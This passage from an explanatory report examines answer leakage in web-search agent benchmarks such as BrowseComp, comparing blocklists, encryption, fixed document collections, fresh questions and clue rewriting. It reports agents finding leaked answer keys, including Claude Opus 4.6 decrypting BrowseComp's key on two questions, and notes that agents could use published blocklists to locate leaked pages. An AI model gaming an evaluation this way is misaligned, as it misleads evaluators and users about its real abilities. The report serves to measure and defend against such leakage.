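The model scored 91.6% on the leaked questions, so the simple comparison gives a gap of 31.8 points. In the rerun with the defences on, its score on these questions fell by 45.1 points to 46.5%, so they were harder for it than the other questions. The next table repeats this calculation for all five models.

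| Model | Gap between leaked and unleaked questions | Fall when the leaked questions ran with defences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.6 points | 25.9 points |
| Apodex-mini | 17.4 points | 4.8 points |
| Agents-A1 | 31.8 points | 45.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 22.6 points | 26.9 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 17.5 points | 11.5 points |

Relative to the rerun, the simple comparison underestimates the effect for three models and overestimates it for the other two. Chance probably explains some of the difference, especially for the models with few leaks.

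Blocking also changed one position in the ranking. Glasseek's own model scored 61.6% with the defences on. Agents-A1 ranked above it with its original score of 63.4%, but fell below it after scoring 58.3% in the rerun. The team doesn't report a leakage rate for its own model.

### Anthropic's corrected scores

After its improved detector flagged 11 problems in Claude Opus 4.6's multi-agent BrowseComp test, Anthropic added the leaks to its blocklist and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions out of 1,266.

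For the best single-agent score, Anthropic instead marked three newly flagged solutions as incorrect without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. This is also a drop of 0.24 points, but it assumes the agent would have failed all three questions without the leaks. If the company had treated the 11 multi-agent solutions the same way, the multi-agent score would have fallen to 85.94%. Marking answers wrong takes less work than rerunning the questions, but it penalises an agent for questions it could have solved without the leaks.

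Anthropic ran the same multi-agent check on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 5 of its 11 flagged answers were still correct. Its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. That drop equals seven questions, but only six answers changed from right to wrong, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Sonnet may have depended more on leaks than Opus, which had 8 of 11 still correct, but the two results are too close to tell.

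Anthropic says the surviving answers "remained correct", which implies that all 11 were correct to begin with. This makes the correction slightly one-sided, because rerunning only correct answers can lower the score but can't raise it. If Opus could solve problems like these 80% of the time without leaks, it would still fail at least three of 11 on a rerun 38% of the time, so the three failures don't prove that the original answers depended on leaked material.

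The small drops don't mean that Opus would rarely find leaks on an unrestricted web. Anthropic already had a blocklist and had to update it, so the flagged cases were ones the earlier version had missed. The *Glasseek* figures come from comparing runs without any such defences to runs with them, which makes a larger drop more likely.

### Removing only the source

*LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the right answers, which is too broad to show what one source contributes. Removing only a question's source document and leaving the other useful pages in place could measure this, but none of these tests did so.

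Researchers would start with questions whose sources they know, and block copies of the questions and marked answers in every run. The same agent would then attempt each question several times under three conditions. It could search all the remaining pages, all except the source, or all except an equally relevant page. For HarbourQA, the source is the Velmouth newsletter, and the comparison page might be a museum's article that covers the same siren and confirms the same clues.

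The comparison is necessary because losing any good page can lower accuracy. Suppose the agent scores 70% with everything available, 66% without the museum articles and 58% without the sources. Accuracy falls by 4 points without the museum articles and by 12 without the sources, so losing the source lowers accuracy by 8 points more than losing a page that is about equally relevant.

Choosing the comparison page would be the hardest part. The page should confirm about as many clues as the source and appear about as often in the agent's search results. If the agent opened the newsletter in half its runs but the museum article in one run in twenty, removing the article would make little difference, however useful it was. Researchers should choose comparison pages before they see any scores, and check in the search records how often the agent reached each one.

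Evaluators who block the source page would also have to remove reprints and long quotations of it, which means checking the text of pages and search results as well as their addresses. This would be much easier with a fixed collection of documents than with the live web.

Some facts may appear only in the source page. For example, if a newsletter is the only page that explains why a council silenced a siren, blocking it makes a question about the reason impossible to answer. The drop in accuracy would then show that the agent needed the newsletter, not that the newsletter let it skip any of the intended work. Before the experiment, researchers should confirm that the remaining pages are enough to answer each question, and set aside any questions that can't be answered from them.

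PubMedQA would be a convenient place to start because every question has a known abstract. The abstract's conclusion usually gives away the answer, so the experiment would also need a condition where the agent can find the abstract with its conclusion removed. For the invented study of honey and coughs, comparing the agent's results with the full and shortened abstracts would show how much the conclusion helps. Comparing its results with the shortened abstract and with no abstract would show how much the context helps, and researchers could compare that with the effect of removing another study of honey and coughs.

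An agent sometimes uses a source to find an answer key, and blocking every copy of the marked answers leaves this indirect help out of the measurement. Rerunning the experiment with those copies available would include it, but the result would then combine both kinds of leakage.

The basic experiment, with 200 questions each run five times under each of three conditions, would cost about $170 at the roughly 6 cents per question that Wang and colleagues paid to run Alibaba's agent. The margin of error on the difference between removing the source and removing the comparison page would be at most 4.4 points. That is small enough to detect an 8-point effect, but detecting a 2-point effect would require several times as many runs.

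## Designing tests that withstand it

Most existing defences protect a benchmark's marked answers but do little to stop search agents from finding a question's source. The table shows how each defence would affect three pages from the HarbourQA example.

| Defence | Dataset page with the answer | Homework thread with the question | Velmouth newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of dataset hosts and benchmark names | Blocked | Usually still available | Still available |
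| Date cutoff just before the benchmark's release | Blocked | Blocked if it is newer | Still available |
| Encrypted answers | Hard to read | Still available | Still available |
| Gated access | Hidden unless someone copies it | Absent unless someone leaks the question | Still available |
| Blocking the recorded source | Still available | Still available | Blocked, except for unknown copies |
| Fixed document collection | Left out | Left out | The designer decides |
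| Fresh questions | Absent until release | Absent until people copy the question | Still available |
| Indirect wording | Still available | Still available | Harder to find |

### Blocklists

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes how its blocklists work. The software removes slashes from a page's address and from every pattern on the list, converts both to lower case, and blocks the page if its address contains any pattern. The list for Humanity's Last Exam has 54 patterns. One covers the code repository of DEER, the report-writing benchmark that reuses questions from the exam, and another covers part of the shopping site AliExpress. Anthropic doesn't explain the AliExpress entry, but shops like this can turn an agent's searches into permanent pages.

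A list like this tends to miss new leaks, because someone usually has to find a page before adding it. It can also block unrelated pages. For example, the pattern "last-exam" would block an article whose address included "last-example".

For BrowseComp, Anthropic uses 14 address patterns and also blocks any search result or page whose text contains the word "browsecomp". The word filter can catch a copy at an unknown address if the copy names the benchmark. A similar filter for HarbourQA would catch most copies of the dataset, but not the homework thread, where a student pasted the question without saying where it came from. *Glasseek* also applies its blocklist to the agent's queries, so an agent can't search for a benchmark by name, but it could still search for an exact sentence from its question.

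Evaluators could block the thread by comparing each page with the question before the agent sees the page. The overlap score that Wang and colleagues calculate after a run would work for this. But the newsletter would get through because it shares almost no wording with the question. On PubMedQA, the same filter would block the source abstract, because its title is the question.

### Cutoffs, encryption and gated access

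A date cutoff can't remove the newsletter either, because the newsletter is older than the test. This may be one reason Perplexity's agents still did much better with a cutoff than without search. Moving the cutoff back far enough to exclude the newsletter would also exclude most other writing about the siren.

Encryption keeps people and search engines from reading the answers by accident, but it is less effective against an agent that can write and run code. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp's answer key on two of the 1,266 questions. Encrypting the questions as well would hide their wording in the official file, but the agent has to receive each question in readable form and can then search for the source.

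Some benchmark makers also put a marker string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it, and a page-reading tool could filter web pages the same way during a test. This works only on copies that include the string, and someone who pastes a single question into a forum will probably leave it out.

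Wang and colleagues recommend controlled access, such as private test sets or questions generated anew for each test. If HarbourQA had always been private, the homework thread might never have existed. But the newsletter would still be online. The questions could also leak during testing, because testing a commercial agent requires sending it the questions, and the agent may send parts of them to search engines and other websites.

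Private questions also make results harder to check. Wang and colleagues want evaluators to publish search records too, but those records contain the questions. As a compromise, evaluators could let auditors see the records under an agreement and publish them only after the questions are retired.

### Blocking each question's source

Blocking a source requires knowing what it is. The HarbourQA writer could have recorded the newsletter's address, but BrowseComp's published dataset contains only questions and answers. *BrowseComp-Plus* therefore had to search for supporting pages, which shows how difficult it is to identify sources afterwards.

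BrowseComp-Plus gave OpenAI's o3 each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. o3 produced no usable evidence for 124 questions. Another 137 were dropped because at least one cited page couldn't be downloaded, and 175 more didn't pass human review. That left 830 questions, so the process failed to produce a complete and verified set of supporting pages for 34% of the benchmark. Even for the other 66%, the supporting pages aren't necessarily the ones the question writers used.

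Blocking a single page may also make little difference, because the final collection has an average of 2.9 documents per question that state or imply the answer. If the evaluator blocks the one the question writer used, an agent could still find the others. That is fine if the evaluator is testing whether the agent can work from independent sources. To make the agent reason from the clues alone, the evaluator would have to block all of these documents, which would also remove any knowledge in them that the task legitimately requires.

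### A fixed collection of documents

BrowseComp-Plus, released in August 2025, has agents search a fixed collection of 100,195 documents instead of the live web.

The supporting documents come from the search with o3. For each clue, annotators marked the passage that supported it, then checked whether the documents together were enough to answer the question. If they weren't, the annotators searched for more evidence for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The work took 14 university students more than 400 hours. When annotators checked samples of each other's work, they agreed over 80% of the time on average.

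A collection with only supporting documents would make the search too easy. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for each one, and downloaded up to 100 results per search. For HarbourQA, a query about steam sirens might add a dozen histories of fog signals that never mention Velmouth.

The collection includes the supporting documents because BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find them. An evaluator can also measure what share of them the agent retrieved. GPT-5 retrieved 79.0% with a search model that compares meaning and 61.7% with keyword search. To check that the collection was sufficient, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, and it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Annotators confirmed that the documents were also sufficient to answer the rest.

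A test of reasoning could use the same method but leave the source out of the collection. HarbourQA, for example, could include general histories of sirens but exclude the newsletter, its reprints, and any page that repeats its account of the complaints. Its designers would still need to check for copied questions, since a search for distracting pages can bring those in. They would need to check each version of the collection only once, and other researchers could repeat the check.

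A fixed collection also makes it possible to compare models fairly. The table shows how two of them did with each search method.

| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |

With the same search method, GPT-4.1 and Opus 4 score within a point of each other. If one developer had tested GPT-4.1 with the better search and another had tested Opus 4 with the worse one, GPT-4.1 would have appeared 20 points ahead. This kind of error is hard to rule out on the live web, where each company may use its own search engine.

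*CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, used BrowseComp-Plus to compare versions of a small model. The model's exact-match score rose from 4.4% before training to 7.7% after the final stage. Because BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents, changes to the web can't explain the improvement, but chance still can. The gain in the final stage, from 6.8% to 7.7%, amounts to about seven of the 830 questions.

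### What is lost by leaving the live web

An agent searching the live web has to cope with pages that change, sites that fail to load, and a search engine whose results outsiders can't fully explain. BrowseComp-Plus removes these difficulties, so it doesn't test some of what makes web research hard. It also excludes questions for which o3 or the annotators couldn't assemble the evidence, and these may be harder than the ones that remain.

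The standard set-up also limits agents to the first 512 tokens of each document that the search returns. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer appears only after that point in every document that contains it. When the researchers let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Other designers could avoid this problem and still use a fixed collection.

To test whether the collection was large enough, the researchers expanded it to 9,771,311 documents and reran two weaker models. (They describe this as about 10 times the original size, but it is about 98 times.) With Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, search by meaning was 6.9 points better than keyword search in the original collection, but only 1.7 points better in the larger one. The researchers conclude that the ranking of the search methods doesn't depend on the collection's size. The ranking did hold in these results, but the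 size of the advantage clearly depends on the collection's size, and the researchers didn't repeat the test with stronger models such as GPT-5.

A fixed document collection protects a test only while the agent can't reach the wider internet. If the agent's code tool has web access, the agent can use it to look for the original questions. Publishing a fixed collection can also add to the leaks that affect tests on the live web. For example, Anthropic's blocklist for BrowseComp includes the paper that introduced BrowseComp-Plus.

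### Fresh questions

*LiveBrowseComp*, from May 2026, keeps the live web but replaces the questions. It examines whether agents discover answers or use search to confirm what they already remember. An agent that remembers the name Velmouth can search for it immediately and skip most of the work. To prevent this, each question requires at least one fact the model is unlikely to have learned.

The makers took events from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They kept events from the previous 90 days and filtered out the well-known ones, since models can learn about major news within days through later training. They kept about 1,000 of 459,000 news articles. They also removed events whose details might soon change, such as a film's total earnings.

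Annotators had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions before they could write questions about these events. A different team reviewed the questions. For every recent page in a question's evidence, the reviewers looked for an older page that would serve equally well, and they discarded the question if they could replace all the recent pages. They also gave each question to three people and discarded it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

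The 11 models tested scored 28.0% to 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract describes a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the results table shows drops of 14 to 36. The rankings also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest score on BrowseComp but outscored five models on LiveBrowseComp.

A separate group of annotators found BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp about equally hard. They solved 30% and 31% of the questions they tried, respectively, and took similar amounts of time. This supports the LiveBrowseComp makers' view that the models' scores fell because memory no longer helped them. The makers also found that agents often finished BrowseComp questions within a few turns, which suggests that the agents had guessed the answer and were only confirming it. Such short runs were much less common on LiveBrowseComp.

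Leakage could explain part of both results. BrowseComp had been public for about a year, while the new questions had had little time to spread. An agent that finds a leaked answer early also finishes in a few turns, an advantage it loses on a new test. *Glasseek* found that leaks added 0.1 to 5.1 points to the BrowseComp scores of five other agents. If the effect was similar here, leakage would account for only a small part of the drop, but LiveBrowseComp's comparison can't separate the effect of leakage from that of memory.

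New questions prevent agents from remembering the answer or finding an old copy of the question, but only for a while. Claude Opus 5, which came out two months after LiveBrowseComp, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so it could have learned some of the events in the benchmark's questions during training, although their obscurity makes this less likely. Freshness also doesn't hide a question's source, because the database entry behind a LiveBrowseComp question is online before the question exists, and agents are supposed to find pages like it. The benchmark's makers keep archived versions so that others can reproduce their results, but a test that depends on freshness also needs a regular supply of new questions. They acknowledge that human writing and checking make each question expensive.

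### The closed-book check

Evaluators can measure how much a model remembers by asking it the questions without search or other outside help. In *Glasseek*, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions this way in a single turn. Open models built on a smaller Alibaba model averaged 1.5%. *Glasseek* attributes the high figure to GPT-5.5's broad knowledge, so the score isn't evidence that the model had seen the test.

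It might seem that subtracting the closed-book score from the score with search would give the number of questions the agent solved by searching. It gives only the minimum. If the model gets a share $c$ right without search and a larger share $s$ right with it, the share it gets right only with search lies between

$$s-c \quad \text{and} \quad \min(s,\,1-c).$$

On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts without tools, and 73.0% with them. It therefore solved between 28.5% and 55.5% of the questions only with tools. The figure is 28.5% if every question it solved without tools was also solved with them, but search can lead a model away from a right answer. The evaluator has to compare the two runs question by question to get the actual figure.

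Evaluators could also report scores on the questions that none of the tested models can answer without search. This would give every model the same test and remove most of the benefit of memory. The remaining questions would be harder than average, though, and the selection would change whenever someone added a model with broader knowledge.

The closed-book check can't detect leakage through search. A model that has memorized nothing about HarbourQA would score zero on the check but could still open the homework thread or the newsletter with web access.

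### Rewriting the clues

A designer who can't remove a source can try to make it harder to find. *Glasseek* does this for its training questions with a system that starts from an obscure target $t$ and collects clues about it. If $C_i$ is the set of things that fit clue $i$, the main clues have to satisfy

$$t \in C_i, \qquad |C_i| \ge \tau, \qquad \bigcap_i C_i = \{t\}.$$

Each clue must fit at least $\tau$ candidates, including the target, but only the target may fit every clue. Suppose the target is the port of Velmouth and $\tau$ is 20. The clues could be that the port replaced a fog bell with a steam siren (true of 40 ports), that a collier struck a mail boat there (25 ports), and that the council silenced a siren there (30 ports). All three qualify if Velmouth is the only port that fits them all. The system can also add distracting clues that are true of the target but fit even more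 candidates, such as that the port has a customs house.

When the system writing a question replaces a recognisable name with a description, "the packet *Swift*" might become "a mail boat that shared its name with a bird known for sleeping in flight". More than one boat may fit, so a solver may have to consider several until a later clue rules some out. The system doesn't have this problem because it started from the answer.

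One model then searches for another target that fits the question, and a second tries to solve the question from scratch. When a search agent answers in too few turns, the system rewrites the clues that let it do so and repeats both checks. If the agent fails, the system marks the question as hard and reviews it again, since it may be ambiguous or impossible.

Rewriting mainly hides the newsletter from an agent's first few queries. An agent can still find an exact copy of the rewritten question as easily as a copy of any other question. *Glasseek* uses the method to produce training data and doesn't test whether it makes agents recover a benchmark's sources less often. Rewriting also makes leaks harder to detect, because it lowers the source's overlap score.

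### What indirect wording costs

Vaguer clues make it more likely that some other answer also fits. Suppose there are 5,000 other ports and each clue fits a random 5% of them, independently of the other clues. With three clues, the expected number of other ports that fit is

$$5{,}000 \times 0.05^3 = 0.625,$$

which gives a 46% chance that there is at least one. If each clue fitted only 1% of ports, the chance would be 0.5%. Adding a fourth 5% clue would reduce it to about 3%, but it would also make the question longer. Real clues overlap, so a designer would often need more than this calculation suggests.

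It is also hard to prove that an answer is unique. LiveBrowseComp ran four models eight times each on every question, had people check whether any of the alternative answers the models gave also fitted, and removed the question if one did. The paper acknowledges that this can't guarantee uniqueness, since all 32 runs may have missed another valid answer.

Disguising clues also makes them less clear. "A steam siren" is a normal way to describe the object, but "a device that used vapour to produce a warning" could also describe a steam whistle. An agent that is good at research might still fail because it chose the wrong interpretation. The more a designer disguises the clues, the more the test measures how well an agent solves riddles, which may be less relevant to the agent's users.

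Rejecting questions that a model solves quickly also biases the test against that model. The filter removes the questions that suit it best, so it will score lower than an equally good model with different strengths. LiveBrowseComp avoids this by using people to decide which questions are too easy.

### What a score report should disclose

No combination of these defences rules out every leak, so readers need enough information to judge how much leakage could have affected a score. The most useful details are what the agent could search, which pages the evaluators blocked, how often each kind of leak occurred, and how the evaluators scored the affected questions. The table compares these details with what the Claude Opus 5 system card discloses in its sections on BrowseComp.

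| What readers need to know | Claude Opus 5 system card |
|---|---|
| Blocked pages | The complete list of patterns and how the software applies them |
| Tools and limits | The tools, and budgets of up to 10 million tokens per question |
| Search for leaked answers | A Claude model and an automated pipeline checked the runs in the multi-agent comparison |
| Number of leaked answers | Not given |
| Recovered wording or sources | Not given |
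| Scoring of flagged questions | Counted as incorrect |
| Score without search | Not given |

Anthropic gave more detail about leaks in some earlier results, reporting both the number of cases and their effect on the score. In February 2026, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detector flagged three more cases of cheating.

The Opus 5 card reports that a team of ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 points above the best single agent. Each flagged question could lower a score by up to 0.08 points, so 13 could lower it by a full point. Readers can't tell how much flagging affected the team's lead without the number of flagged questions for each set-up. If the team found more leaked answers than the single agent and would have solved those questions anyway, its real advantage is larger than 3.1 points.

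Reports should also say how many attempts each agent had. *Glasseek*'s own model scored 54.5% on BrowseComp on its first attempt, but 61.6% when it could start again after running out of turns. Tools and limits also affect scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 38.3% on LiveBrowseComp in its makers' tests and 48.1% in *Glasseek*'s. This difference is larger than any overall effect *Glasseek* found from leaks, though it isn't a measure of leakage.

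Evaluators should report how they recognised a question's source, how many runs reached it, and whether agents were meant to find it. If they used only an overlap score, "no leaks found" applies only to copied wording. They should also report the detector's accuracy on a hand-checked sample.

Search agents can use a published blocklist to find leaked material. Anthropic's rule against pages that contain "browsecomp" would block the Opus 5 card during a BrowseComp test, but its list for Humanity's Last Exam has no pattern that matches the card's address. Anthropic's own agents still couldn't open the pages listed in the card, but an agent in someone else's test, with a shorter blocklist, could use the card to find them. Evaluators who publish a blocklist should add the list's own address to it, and others who run the same benchmark should block that address too.
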